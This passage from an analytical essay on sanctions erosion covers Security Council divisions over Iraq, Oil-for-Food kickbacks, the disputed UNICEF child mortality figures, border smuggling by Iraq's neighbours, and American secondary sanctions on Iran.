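The United States, which led the coalition, was growing cautious too. In August 1998 Scott Ritter, a senior inspector, resigned and accused the Council of refusing to enforce its own resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Fixes Sanctions on Iraq, Seeks Renewed Cooperation* cites a *Washington Post* report from the next day that Albright or other top American officials had contacted the head of UNSCOM at least six times since November 1997 to prevent planned inspections. Albright acknowledged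 discussing timing and tactics but denied telling the UNSCOM head how to do his job. By September the Clinton administration was trying to hand the problem back to the Council, especially to France, Russia and China, which had argued Iraq's case.

### Bombing and the rival drafts, 1998–1999

In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without asking the Council. No UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. In January 1999 President Clinton widened the list of targets that American pilots could attack in the no-fly zones, the areas of northern and southern Iraq that the United States and Britain had closed to Iraqi aircraft.

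The Council then spent a year arguing about what should replace UNSCOM. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, gave his side of the dispute at the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting* (1999). Panels led by Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, had concluded that inspectors could resolve the remaining weapons questions within a long-term monitoring system. In April Russia proposed a resolution adopting the panels' advice, but other members blocked it. In June France, China and Russia proposed a joint draft, while Britain promoted its own.

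The drafts differed most over what would trigger relief. Russia argued that completing disarmament should end the sanctions for good, so progress should be enough to suspend them. Lavrov feared that the British wording would let the United States demand near-complete disarmament before any suspension and then postpone the suspension indefinitely. He also objected to requiring "full cooperation", because a finding that Iraq had not fully cooperated had preceded the bombing. Britain gave way on both points. The final text, Resolution 1284, required Iraq to cooperate and make progress for 120 days before the Council could suspend the sanctions, according to UN Newswire's *Security Council Sets Up New System* (1999). The resolution also removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales.

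Russia, China and France still abstained. A veto would have gained them little, because the embargo had no end date and defeating the new resolution would have left the older, stricter rules in place. The reverse veto thus kept the sanctions legally in force even as support for them declined. The three could obtain small improvements by letting American and British resolutions pass, but they could not end the sanctions. They could, however, decline to help, and Lavrov said that Russia's abstention did not oblige it to "play along" with attempts to impose the resolution by force.

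Iraq could see from the 11–0 vote that France, Russia and China would not press it to comply, although the resolution was as legally binding as one passed 15–0. The *New York Times*' *UN Council Adopts Critical Resolution on Iraq* (1999) described the vote as a message of division. Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors.

### How Iraq used Oil-for-Food

By then Iraq could offer its supporters trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme, because it chose who bought its oil and who supplied its goods. Buyers paid a UN-approved price into an account that the UN controlled, and the UN used the account to pay suppliers of approved goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion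 of goods from 3,614.

At first Iraq sold oil to any willing buyer. It even favoured some American companies, hoping to soften American policy, and gave their allocations to Russian companies when the policy didn't change. From mid-1998 a group of ministers under the vice president allocated the oil on political grounds. They refused direct sales to American, British and Japanese companies and favoured companies from France, Russia and China because these countries were permanent members of the UN Security Council that wanted the sanctions lifted.

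Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of oil, or 30% of the total, and Russia's energy ministry proposed lists of companies to receive it. French companies contracted for $4.4 billion and Chinese companies for $4.9 billion, including the London subsidiary of a Chinese state company. Some foreign firms posed as French to get the privileges Iraq gave French companies. One Swiss trader bought oil as "Vitol France", a company that did not exist. In October 1998 a French official complained to Iraq that British and American firms were posing as French, and Iraq's vice president told ministries to check where companies were registered.

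Iraq also gave allocations to individuals and parties that had spoken up for it. The recipients needed no knowledge of the oil business, because they could sell a trader the right to buy oil at the official price. France's former ambassador to the UN acknowledged selling one allocation in 2001, which earned him $165,725, or about eight cents a barrel.

Later Iraq also wanted cash as well as political support, and it took most of the cash from the companies that sold it goods. From mid-1999 it charged them inflated fees for transport inside Iraq, and from 2000 it generally demanded a further 10% of each contract. A company that wanted $1 million for a shipment of trucks could write the contract for $1.1 million, collect that sum from the UN account and secretly send $100,000 to an Iraqi account in Jordan. The company lost nothing, and Iraq in effect received $100,000 of its own oil money free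 of UN controls.

From the autumn of 2000, buyers of Iraqi oil paid a surcharge, usually between 10 and 30 cents a barrel. At 25 cents, the surcharge on a cargo of two million barrels was $500,000. Some companies delivered the money in cash to Iraqi embassies. Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, reported that Zarubezhneft, a Russian state company, paid more than $8 million in surcharges, much of it at the Iraqi embassy in Moscow.

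| Source of illicit income | Amount | Companies whose contracts involved payments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fees of about 10% on goods contracts | $1.02 billion | 2,253 (with transport fees) |
| Transport fees on goods contracts | $0.53 billion | (included above) |
| Oil surcharges | $0.23 billion | 139 |
| Total | $1.8 billion | |

The inquiry warned that some of the companies it counted may not have known about the payments, because an agent or a later buyer may have made them. Oil smuggling outside the programme was also a larger breach of the sanctions than abuse within it. The inquiry valued the smuggled oil, which went largely through Iraq's neighbours, at $10.99 billion, according to its findings on ReliefWeb, a UN information service.

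Iraq's two aims turned out to conflict. When it tried to add a surcharge of 50 cents a barrel at the end of 2000, its regular customers refused, and four trading companies that had previously had little direct access to its oil came to finance more than 60% of its sales. Iraq had spent four years buying goodwill in Paris, but the two companies that had bought most of France's share stopped signing contracts once the surcharges began.

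The surcharges ended in the autumn of 2002, after some members of the sanctions committee began withholding approval of the oil price until tankers had loaded, so buyers could no longer count on a margin from which to pay Iraq. Because the committee decided by consensus, a few members could tighten the programme without persuading the others. They could have done so sooner. Volcker blamed the UN's staff, its member states and the Council for the scandal, as UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005) reported.

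### The child mortality figures

The embargo caused severe hardship. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and bombing in 1991 had wrecked its power and water systems. Output per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The public health impact of sanctions* (2000). Government rations may have prevented mass starvation, but middle-class salaries became almost worthless.

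The claim that did most harm to the sanctions was that they had killed 500,000 children. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, surveyed 24,000 households in government-controlled parts of Iraq and found that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per thousand births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That number therefore combined deaths from the reported increase with deaths that further progress might have prevented, but many people blamed all of them on the sanctions.

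*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) describes how later surveys discredited the result. After the 2003 invasion, researchers carried out three large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011. In each, they collected women's full birth histories, which allowed them to estimate child death rates in the 1990s as well. None of the surveys showed a huge and lasting rise after 1990. All three put the rate for 1995–2000 near 40 per thousand, less than a third of the 1999 figure. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates were still low.

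Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data. It had supplied the interviewers in the centre and south of the country, and could have altered the results in the field or when clerks entered them into computers. An independent panel examined the survey at the time and found nothing wrong, although there had been an earlier warning. A 1995 survey in Baghdad, which also used government field staff, had led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When interviewers returned with foreign supervisors, many mothers did not confirm the deaths it had recorded, but few people noticed the correction.

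The agreement of three later surveys is strong evidence that the reported increase was false, but it does not show that the embargo was harmless to children. All three surveys suggest a slight rise in deaths around 1991, and Iraq's progress lagged well behind its neighbours', although Dyson and Cetorelli attribute most of the lag to Saddam Hussein's rule and his wars. A 2025 comparison of many countries, *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, found that sanctions, particularly those imposed by the United States, raise death rates substantially. This is a reason to doubt that Iraq escaped such harm entirely, but it does not make the 1999 figure credible.

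In 1999, however, most people believed it. Malaysia's ambassador cited the half a million deaths when he told the Council why he would not support resolution 1284. That August, Lopez and Cortright, who later defended the sanctions, wrote in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq* (1999) that the costs of the sanctions far outweighed the gains. UN staff also turned against the policy they were carrying out. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, had resigned in protest in 1998. His successor, Hans von Sponeck, did the same in February 2000, and the head of the World Food Programme's office in Iraq followed within days.

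### Flights to Baghdad and the revised sanctions

Iraq reopened Baghdad's airport in August 2000. In September, Russian and French aircraft landed there with officials, doctors and humanitarian cargo, and planes from Arab countries soon followed. The United States and Britain held that every flight needed the sanctions committee's approval. Russia and France replied that the 1990 resolution on air traffic restricted cargo, and that for passengers they only had to notify the committee. France notified the committee and flew without waiting for an answer.

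The flights carried little of economic value, but they mattered because two permanent members had publicly acted on their own reading of the rules and faced no consequences. By October the air embargo had largely ceased to operate, although the text of the resolution had not changed since August.

The new Bush administration tried to save the sanctions by narrowing them. Colin Powell, its secretary of state, proposed to free ordinary civilian trade and keep strict controls on arms and on goods with military uses. The old procedure had let any committee member put a contract on hold, and the United States had done so more than any other member. During the negotiations Powell agreed to release many of these contracts, which allowed Russian, Chinese and French companies to deliver their goods. The Council adopted the new system unanimously in May 2002.

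This was a rare case of a sanctions coalition partly re-forming. The United States achieved this by dropping the parts of the embargo that the others no longer wanted to enforce and by letting their companies profit from the change. The unanimous vote did not close the smuggling routes or the pipeline that Syria had reopened.

### Money, conscience or rivalry

Russia's commercial motive is documented in a letter that its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent to the UN secretary-general in August 2000. He wrote that Iraq could not repay its debt of more than $7.8 billion to Russia. He put Russia's total losses from the sanctions at over $22.7 billion, compared with trade of about $2 billion a year in the late 1980s. These are Russia's own figures, and a creditor may overstate its losses, but even a fraction of these amounts would have mattered to Russia in the 1990s.

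Larger gains would come if the embargo ended, and Iraq had arranged matters so that Russia, China and France would benefit most. In 1997 the Russian company Lukoil signed a contract to develop part of West Qurna, one of Iraq's largest oil fields, and China's national oil company signed one for the al-Ahdab field. Neither could begin serious work until the sanctions ended. French companies negotiated for fields of their own. Lopez and Cortright note that foreign investment might have raised Iraq's output to as much as seven million barrels a day, from a peak of about three million before the war.

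France and Russia were pressing for sanctions relief by 1994, two years before Oil-for-Food began and four years before Iraq started allocating oil for political reasons. These dates do not fit a simple account in which Iraq bought their votes. Iraqi officials told Volcker's investigators that they rewarded countries and people who were already friendly. France kept opposing American policy after its companies lost most of their oil purchases. Egypt, Kenya and Malaysia abstained even though they had no comparable debts or oil fields at stake. Trade probably does more to explain why Russia and France were the most persistent critics of the embargo than why so many other governments agreed with them.

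Timing is also a problem for the view that humanitarian objections caused the drift. The UNICEF survey appeared in August 1999, after the abstentions of 1997 and the joint draft by France, China and Russia. Its figures cannot have started the drift, though they made it respectable and the American position harder to defend. Malaysia's speech that December was largely about the suffering of Iraqis, but Lavrov gave the subject only a few lines and spent most of his speech on UNSCOM, the criteria for suspension and the use of force.

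Lavrov's speech is better evidence of resentment of American power. He called the bombing illegal, pointed out that the Council had never authorised the no-fly zones and accused some countries of pursuing their own agendas against Iraq's government. Graham-Brown had written in 1995 that Russia was using Iraq to reassert itself as a world power. But rivalry alone does not explain why the Council unanimously imposed a travel ban in November 1997 or why its votes in 2002 were unanimous.

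Those votes make more sense if the American refusal to link relief to disarmament did much to weaken support for enforcement. Russia and France had agreed only to disarm Iraq, and they learned from Albright's speech that enforcement was now meant to keep it poor until Saddam Hussein fell. The policy also reduced the inspectors' leverage. Ekeus described sanctions as the stick and their removal as the carrot, and the United States had taken the carrot away. Albright's former spokesman, James Rubin, later defended the policy in remarks collected by CASI, a British campaign group, arguing that simply lifting sanctions was too risky given Saddam Hussein's record. That was a serious worry, but it was an argument for a different agreement from the one the Council had made in 1991.

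Commercial interest and the dispute over aims are hard to separate in 2002 because Powell narrowed the purpose of the sanctions and released the contracts at the same time. Fatigue in the strict sense explains the move away from enforcement less well than either. After December 1996 Russian and French companies were earning billions from Iraq, so their losses were falling just as their governments began to abstain.

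### Whether the eroded sanctions still worked

Lopez and Cortright argue that the sanctions achieved their main aim even as support for them declined. Iraq spent more than $15 billion on its military in 1989, but the American government estimated that it spent less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. By 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have at its earlier pace. The embargo also denied the Iraqi government as much as $250 billion in oil revenue, by some estimates.

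Iraq's illegal income looks modest by comparison. An American government audit estimated it at $10.1 billion for 1997 to 2002, or about $1.7 billion a year. Lopez and Cortright contend that Iraq spent most of it on the army's upkeep, the security services, palaces and bribes, leaving almost nothing for new weapons.

Enforcement also held best against Iraq's weapons programs, where it mattered most. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 vessels in the Gulf over ten years. In 1995 an Israeli tip led American agents to 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan bound for Iraq, and inspectors recovered another batch from the bottom of the Tigris. Governments that tolerated trucks full of cheap fuel, or flew their officials to Baghdad, still did not want Iraq to have nuclear weapons. Enforcement therefore eroded selectively, which a single measure of trade with the sanctioned country would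 not show.

The effects of the sanctions are hard to separate from those of the inspections. By 1998, UNSCOM had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons, including 480,000 litres of chemical agent, and accounted for all but two of its 819 Scud missiles. The next four years are a partial test of the sanctions, because Iraq had no inspectors and more illegal income than before. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no revived nuclear, chemical or biological programme. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres, which Iraq agreed to destroy. Industrial capacity had decayed at most of the sites the nuclear inspectors visited. This supports Lopez and Cortright, although the threat of more air strikes may also have deterred Iraq.

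Their further claim that the revised system could have continued indefinitely is weaker. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had supported the invasion, argued in January 2004 that containment would soon have collapsed and that Saddam Hussein would then have rebuilt his weapons. Later that year, the American-led team that had searched Iraq concluded that Saddam hoped to resume some programmes once the sanctions were gone. The revised sanctions operated for only ten months before the invasion, and the United States was openly threatening war for much of that time. Nobody knows how long Russia, France and China would have kept enforcing them if inspectors had declared Iraq disarmed.

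## Iraq's neighbours and the attempt to compensate them

Jordan, Turkey and Syria had to enforce the embargo at their own borders while France, Russia and China argued about it in New York. In 1990 Iraq supplied more than 85% of Jordan's crude oil. Turkey's trade with Iraq had been worth over $2 billion a year, and Syria had been planning to buy Iraqi oil at less than half the market price. Unless someone compensated them, all three governments had good reason to cheat.

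### What Article 50 offered

Article 50 of the UN Charter entitles states harmed by enforcing sanctions, including states outside the UN, to consult the Security Council, but not to receive money (United Nations, *Article 50*). The Council does not have to solve their problems, and the article sets no deadline or method for checking a claim.

Twenty-one states, from Jordan, Syria and India to Uruguay and the Seychelles, sought relief under Article 50 of the UN Charter in 1990 and 1991. Jordan claimed a direct loss of at least $1.5 billion a year. Syria's claim included 4 million barrels a year of cheap oil that Iraq would no longer deliver. The sanctions committee set up a working group to assess the requests, and the usual result was an appeal to other governments and aid agencies for help. In March 1991 the twenty-one states jointly complained that these appeals "have not evoked responses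 commensurate with the urgent needs". The response was another appeal, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), a volume of the Volcker inquiry that traces the smuggling through UN and Iraqi records.

### Jordan's oil

Jordan applied for relief two weeks after the embargo began. Its ambassador told the sanctions committee that "no State should be asked to commit economic suicide". President George H. W. Bush had already offered King Hussein financial help in return for compliance. Jordan promised to enforce the sanctions but said it would keep importing Iraqi oil until it had an alternative. Saudi Arabia was the obvious alternative supplier, but its relations with Jordan were collapsing, and it reportedly cut off supplies that September.

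In late January 1991, during the war, American aircraft bombed five tanker trucks that were carrying Iraqi oil to Jordan. The State Department called Jordan's imports a clear violation of the embargo. In May, however, the sanctions committee agreed to "take note" of the imports until Jordan found another supplier. Nobody objected or explained what the phrase meant. Some diplomats later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that they thought the sanctions committee had approved the trade, while others considered it illegal but tolerated. When Jordan asked in 1997 to bring the oil in by sea as well, the United States and Britain replied that the sanctions committee had never approved any of the imports. They refused the new request but did not interfere with the truck deliveries.

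Jordan had said the oil would only pay off a $310 million Iraqi debt and promised monthly reports. In 1993 Paul Conlon, a UN official, compared those reports with the trade statistics Jordan sent to another UN department. For 1992, Jordan had reported $256 million of oil to the committee and about $426 million to the other department. Conlon estimated, on admittedly speculative assumptions, that the debt would have been paid off by April 1992. Some committee members received his memorandum, but the committee's records show no discussion of it.

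Iraq sold oil to Jordan on generous terms. From 1991 to 1993 it gave Jordan 33,000 barrels a day free and charged about $16 a barrel for the rest. At that price, the free oil was worth roughly $190 million a year. From 1994 half the oil was free and Jordan bought the other half at a discount. The last agreement, for 2003, appears in *Translations of Iraq's Bilateral Trade Protocols*, an annex to the report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion. Saddam Hussein granted Jordan $300 million of oil for that year, and Iraq took 40% off any part of the price above $20 a barrel. With crude at $30, Jordan saved $4 a barrel before any other discount.

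American aid to Jordan totalled at least $2.4 billion between 1991 and 2003, but $980 million of that arrived in 2003, and the average over the previous twelve years was about $120 million a year. In the early 1990s, the free Iraqi oil was worth more to Jordan than a typical year of American aid, and the two together covered about a fifth of what Jordan said it was losing.

### Why the United States waived the penalties

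American law barred aid to countries that broke the sanctions on Iraq unless the president decided the aid was in the national interest. Presidents made that decision for Jordan every year from 1991 to 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, successive administrations issued annual waivers for Turkey too.

Officials gave the Independent Inquiry Committee three reasons for tolerating Jordan's purchases of Iraqi oil: Jordan was poor, it mattered to the Middle East peace process, and nobody had found it another source of cheap oil. Britain had asked Saudi Arabia to sell to Jordan at a discount, but the Saudis refused. In August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan and King Hussein gave him asylum, an American envoy visited Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, reportedly to find replacement oil. King Hussein denounced Iraq's government in a speech but said he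 would not close the border.

Other members of the Security Council mostly treated the trade as a matter settled between Jordan and the United States. A German official said it did not come up in the sanctions committee because the Americans informally allowed it. The committee decided by consensus, so it could not have acted against American wishes.

Washington got some enforcement in return. From 1994 Jordan paid Lloyd's Register, a British inspection firm, to check cargo around the clock at Aqaba, its only major port. But the inspectors had to accept Jordanian customs' definition of food. In 2000 they reported releasing more than four million cigarettes and 700,000 bottles of whiskey to Iraq as "foodstuffs". Jordan ended the contract that December and apparently never replaced the firm.

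Toleration of smuggling went furthest just before the invasion. In February and March 2003 a company acting for Jordan's government bought 7.7 million barrels of oil from an Iraqi terminal that the UN had not authorised for exports, paying about $7 a barrel when the market price was about $26. The Independent Inquiry Committee calls this the largest smuggling episode of the Oil-for-Food period and concludes that the United States approved it. The State Department would say only that its actions were consistent with its general policy.

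### Turkey's trucks

Turkey's border with Iraq ran along the Kurdish north, which Baghdad no longer controlled. By the end of 1991, newspapers were reporting up to 600 trucks a day carrying fuel into Turkey and returning with food and other goods. Kurdish groups charged the drivers for passage and had few other sources of income. With Turkey's help, American and British aircraft were protecting these Kurds from Saddam Hussein. A serious attempt to stop the trucks would have hurt both Turkey and the Kurds, who were partners of the United States.

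The UN had inspectors at the main crossing, but their instructions were to deal only with goods traded under the Oil-for-Food Programme. By mid-1998 about 850 Turkish trucks were reportedly entering Iraq each day.

Turkey received one recurring form of compensation. The Oil-for-Food resolution required Iraq to export most of its legal oil through a pipeline to the Turkish coast, and Turkey could import oil to cover its pipeline fees of about $48 million every 90 days, or about $195 million a year. Turkey called its revenues from the programme "negligible" compared with its losses, which it estimated at $35 billion by 1999.

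In August 1996 Turkey asked under Article 50 for permission to import Iraqi oil much as Jordan did. The sanctions committee put off the request month after month because it feared setting a precedent for wider exceptions. The United States opposed both the request and a French proposal to study the neighbours' losses. In June 1998, though, a White House spokesman called the smuggling into Turkey inevitable, and that December the State Department waived the penalty on Turkish aid. Refusing a formal exemption while tolerating the smuggling probably suited Washington, because other states could have cited an exemption in their own claims. The United States could tolerate smuggling by its friends and still object to it elsewhere.

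Turkey stopped waiting in January 2000 and signed a trade agreement with Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Finance and Procurement* found that Turkish buyers paid about $6 a barrel less than the UN-approved price. They had contracted for about 20 million barrels in the first year, so the discount could have been worth around $120 million.

### Syria's pipeline

Syria had joined the coalition against Iraq in 1990, and the two governments had been enemies for years. A pipeline from Iraq's northern oil fields to the Syrian coast had been shut since 1982. Iraq asked in 1996 to export legal oil through it, but the Security Council never agreed. In May 2000 the two countries signed a trade agreement. Iraq sent workers who repaired the line in about twenty days, and in November Iraq began pumping roughly 150,000 barrels a day through it.

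Syria also paid about $6 a barrel below the UN price. It used the Iraqi oil at home and exported more of its own at full price. At 150,000 barrels a day, the discount alone was worth nearly $330 million a year. Iraq got military goods as well as money, because Syria was more willing than any other neighbour to let them through.

Britain asked the sanctions committee for an urgent meeting, but the committee took a month to discuss the pipeline. Britain and the United States wanted to send Syria a letter asking whether the reports were true. Russia's delegate objected that "a question was halfway to an accusation", and France and Russia refused to single out Syria while Jordan and Turkey were trading as well. The committee never sent the letter. In 2002 Syria joined the Security Council and could block any inquiry itself. Its delegate said that Syria "had not paid a single cent to Iraq". Iraqi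 records show that it had paid $2.81 billion by March 2003. When the pipeline stopped during the invasion, Syria's state oil company told customers it was cutting exports by 40%.

Syria's violation was much easier to defend because the United States and Britain had tolerated violations by Jordan and Turkey. The *Middle East Economic Survey*, a trade journal, wrote in October 2000 that Washington could not ignore violations by its friends and expect others to comply. The double standard was real, although France and Russia may have used it as an excuse, since their own companies were doing well in Iraq.

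### How much the border trade was worth

| Buyer | Value of oil supplied (Independent Inquiry Committee) | Iraq's earnings under trade agreements (Iraq Survey Group) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jordan, 1991–2003 | nearly $6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Syria, 2000–2003 | $3.13 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Turkey, 2000–2003 | $0.81 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Egypt, 2001–2002 | $0.04 billion | $0.03 billion |

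The figures for Turkey leave out the truck trade of the 1990s. Iraq also sold more than $1 billion of oil to other buyers outside these agreements.

The Iraq Survey Group put Iraq's total illicit income at $10.9 billion, including about $8 billion from the trade agreements and $1.7 billion from surcharges and kickbacks inside the Oil-for-Food Programme. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, mistakenly attributes the whole $10.9 billion to smuggling. The mistake is understandable, because Volcker's figure for smuggled oil alone is almost the same. His figure appears to be the value of all the oil that left Iraq outside the programme, including oil that earned Iraq little or nothing.

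The kickbacks got most of the attention, although the border trade was several times larger. Democracy Now! (2005), an American news programme, pointed this out when Volcker published his last report. It added that a Senate investigation had found the Bush administration knew of the smuggling and did nothing. The early trade with Jordan probably mattered most to Iraq's government. The Iraq Survey Group estimates that this trade brought in about $400 million a year from 1991 to 1995, and judges that it enabled the government to survive financially until legal oil sales began.

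### Why compensation did not last

Suppose a neighbour loses $400 million of profit a year by enforcing an embargo, and the coalition gives it $1.2 billion at the start, enough to cover three years of losses. After ten years the neighbour has lost $4 billion, of which $2.8 billion is uncompensated. Worse for the coalition, by the fourth year the grant no longer gives the neighbour a reason to keep enforcing, because it would keep the money even if it reopened the border. Compensation counts in the participation condition only if a government would forfeit it by leaving.

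The coalition then has to pay the neighbour again, punish it or let it trade. Letting it trade is the easiest choice politically, because no parliament has to approve the money when the target pays the neighbour through discounts and free oil.

Jordan's case fits this only in part. American aid came every year and legally depended on compliance, so it could have worked as a continuing payment for enforcement. But the waivers removed that condition, and Jordan received the aid whether or not it enforced the embargo. Most of the twenty-one states that applied in 1990 and 1991 received almost no compensation, even at the start.

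There were also good reasons not to pay every claim in full. Jordan claimed $1.5 billion a year, more than twice its entire 1990 trade with Iraq of $631 million. The claim included the $310 million debt, which Jordan could lose only once. Turkey claimed $27.3 billion by mid-1996, or over $4.5 billion a year, which was also more than twice its earlier trade with Iraq. And the profit on trade is much smaller than its value. Lost transit fees and other business could explain some of the difference, but nobody can say how much because the sanctions committee never agreed to have the Turkish figures checked.

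Another objection is that the money and favours went to states with leverage. Jordan and Turkey had something the United States needed, and a Russian official complained that Washington favoured Jordan over the other applicants. If a coalition pays the members that can do it most damage, others learn to threaten damage too. But the practical reason to pay neighbours is also that they can wreck the embargo. Compensating Uruguay might have been fairer, but it would not have closed any route out of Iraq.

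### Attempts at reform

In 1999 Britain and the Netherlands tried to bring Turkey's trade with Iraq under UN control. Turkey would have bought Iraqi oil legally and paid into a supervised account, and Iraq could have spent the money only on approved Turkish goods. The Kurds objected that they would lose their income, Turkey was unhappy with the plan, and Russia feared that it would help northern Iraq to break away. Britain and the Netherlands dropped the plan.

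In May 2001 Britain and the United States made a broader offer to all of Iraq's neighbours. Each could import up to 150,000 barrels of oil a day, agree its own price with Iraq and pay in goods or into a supervised account. This would have legalised most of the existing trade, including the discounts, in exchange for monitoring at the borders. Iraq warned Turkey of "severe consequences" if it took part, and put similar pressure on Jordan and Syria. All three opposed the plan. Russia, France and China would not regulate the trade without the neighbours' support, and Britain withdrew the proposal before a vote. By then Iraq was in effect compensating its neighbours itself, and it could stop if they began to enforce the sanctions.

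In 1992 UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the Security Council work with international lenders to protect states hurt by enforcing sanctions against any country. In 1995 he suggested that UN staff estimate those states' losses before the Council imposed sanctions and assess claims under Article 50 afterwards. The General Assembly debated the idea for years, but governments never set up a compensation fund. The Council turned instead to narrower sanctions on arms, particular goods and named people, which usually cost the target's neighbours much less.

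## Iran: American secondary sanctions in place of agreement, 1996–2020

The UN Security Council never banned Iran's crude oil exports, and in 1995 European governments refused to join an American ban on trade with Iran. The United States then began to threaten foreign companies directly with sanctions, whether or not their governments supported the policy. This worked far better than its critics expected, first alongside a willing coalition and later without one.

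### The 1996 Act and the blocking statute

In 1995 Iran opened its oil and gas fields to foreign investors. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act, which Congress passed the following year, required the president to penalise any company in the world that invested more than $40 million in those fields in one year. The penalties included losing large US bank loans and US government contracts. The threshold for Iran fell to $20 million after a year because American allies had not imposed sanctions of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* calls the Act the first major extraterritorial sanction on Iran. The Act did not penalise companies for buying Iranian oil.

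The EU responded in 1996 with a blocking statute, a regulation that forbade European companies to obey certain American sanctions and let them claim compensation in European courts for losses the sanctions caused. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived the penalties on Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia for their joint investment in Iran. Other investors could reasonably conclude that the United States would not punish a large company from a friendly country. Between 2002 and 2005 the EU was negotiating a trade agreement with Iran.

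Congress gave the Act an expiry date and has repeatedly postponed it, most recently to 31 December 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the *Solidify Iran Sanctions Act of 2025*, which would remove the date. By August 2026 the Senate had voted 86–11 for a bill that would extend the Act by five years, according to FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group.

### How the threat reaches a bank

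Later American laws targeted foreign banks. A foreign bank with no American branch usually keeps an account at a bank in the United States to make and receive dollar payments. Under a 2010 law, the US Treasury must have that account closed if it finds that the foreign bank carried out a significant transaction for certain listed Iranian banks or companies. The Treasury does this by giving an order to American banks, which it already regulates, and does not have to take the foreign bank to court.

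Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from Iranian customers and $200 million from business that requires dollars. (These figures are invented.) A 2.5% chance that the Treasury will close its account means an expected loss of $5 million, equal to its Iranian earnings. If the chance is any higher, the bank does better by dropping its Iranian customers. A manufacturer that sells machinery to Iran then cannot collect payment, so it may leave too, even if nobody has threatened it.

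The Treasury rarely had to carry out the threat. Its officials began visiting foreign banks in 2006, before the 2010 law, and by early 2013 they had persuaded at least 80 to stop handling Iranian transactions. In July 2012 the Treasury used the law to cut off two banks, the Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. It reinstated Elaf ten months later, after the bank had reduced its Iranian business.

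Fines made the danger of doing business with Iran more vivid. The Dutch bank ING paid $619 million in 2012 and the French bank BNP Paribas $9 billion in 2014, in both cases for dealings with Iran and other countries. The banks had moved the money through the American financial system, so they were punished under ordinary American law rather than secondary sanctions, but bank directors had little reason to care about the difference.

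### Janeba's model of the United States, the EU and Iran

Janeba (2023), in *Extraterritorial trade sanctions*, asks why the United States carried out secondary sanctions if the threat alone should have been enough. In the model, the United States and the EU each announce what they will do if Iran builds a nuclear weapon, and Iran then decides whether to build one. Janeba has to assume that the other two will do what they announced, because once Iran had the weapon, cutting off trade would only cost them money.

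In a hypothetical example, the weapon is worth 10 to Iran, which would lose 4 if American trade stopped and 8 if European trade stopped. Neither loss alone outweighs the weapon, but together they come to 12. If the United States and Europe both threaten ordinary sanctions, Iran gives up the weapon and trade continues.

If the EU refuses to threaten anything, the United States can threaten secondary sanctions instead. Janeba assumes that European firms forced to choose would prefer the American market, so Iran again faces a loss of 12 and gives up the weapon. No trade stops, and the United States loses only some goodwill for breaking the usual rules of international commerce. If that loss is 2 and the harm to the United States from an Iranian weapon would be 6, the threat is worth making. A joint threat of ordinary sanctions would be better still, because it achieves the same result without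 the loss of goodwill.

All this depends on whether inspectors can verify what Iran is doing. Janeba adds a second activity, Iran's support for terrorism abroad, which outsiders cannot verify well enough to include in a bargain. If Iran spends part of its trade income on such support, the United States may want to stop the trade itself. Janeba also assumes in this version that Iran values the weapon too highly to give it up under any sanctions.

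The next table shows the American choice when the EU wants to keep trading. The numbers are again invented, and they leave out the harm from the weapon, which is the same in every row.

| American policy | Gain from trade with Iran | Harm from terrorism | Lost goodwill | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No sanctions | 3 | −10 | 0 | −7 |
| Ordinary sanctions | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Secondary sanctions | 0 | −3 | −2 | −5 |

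Ordinary sanctions are the worst choice because the United States gives up its own trade while Iran keeps earning money in Europe. Secondary sanctions are the best, and this time the United States carries them out. But if the lost goodwill rises from 2 to 5, the total for secondary sanctions falls to −8, and the United States does better with no sanctions.

Janeba argues that two of these quantities changed before 2018. President Trump cared less than President Obama about losing foreign goodwill, and the shale boom had reduced what the United States could gain from Iranian oil.

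Janeba admits that the evidence is circumstantial. The point about shale is also weaker than it looks, because the United States had not imported Iranian crude for decades and so had little trade to lose. Shale probably mattered more by adding to world supply. Under the American oil sanctions of 2012, the president had to determine that other producers could supply enough oil before penalising purchases from Iran.

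### Agreement and pressure together, 2010–2013

European governments came to support heavy sanctions as Iran's nuclear programme grew. In June 2010 the Security Council adopted resolution 1929, which linked major sectors of Iran's economy to the programme, and the EU based measures nearly as broad as the American ones on it. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, froze the assets of Iran's central bank and barred European firms from insuring Iranian oil cargoes. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment instructions between banks, expelled 14 Iranian banks at the EU's request.

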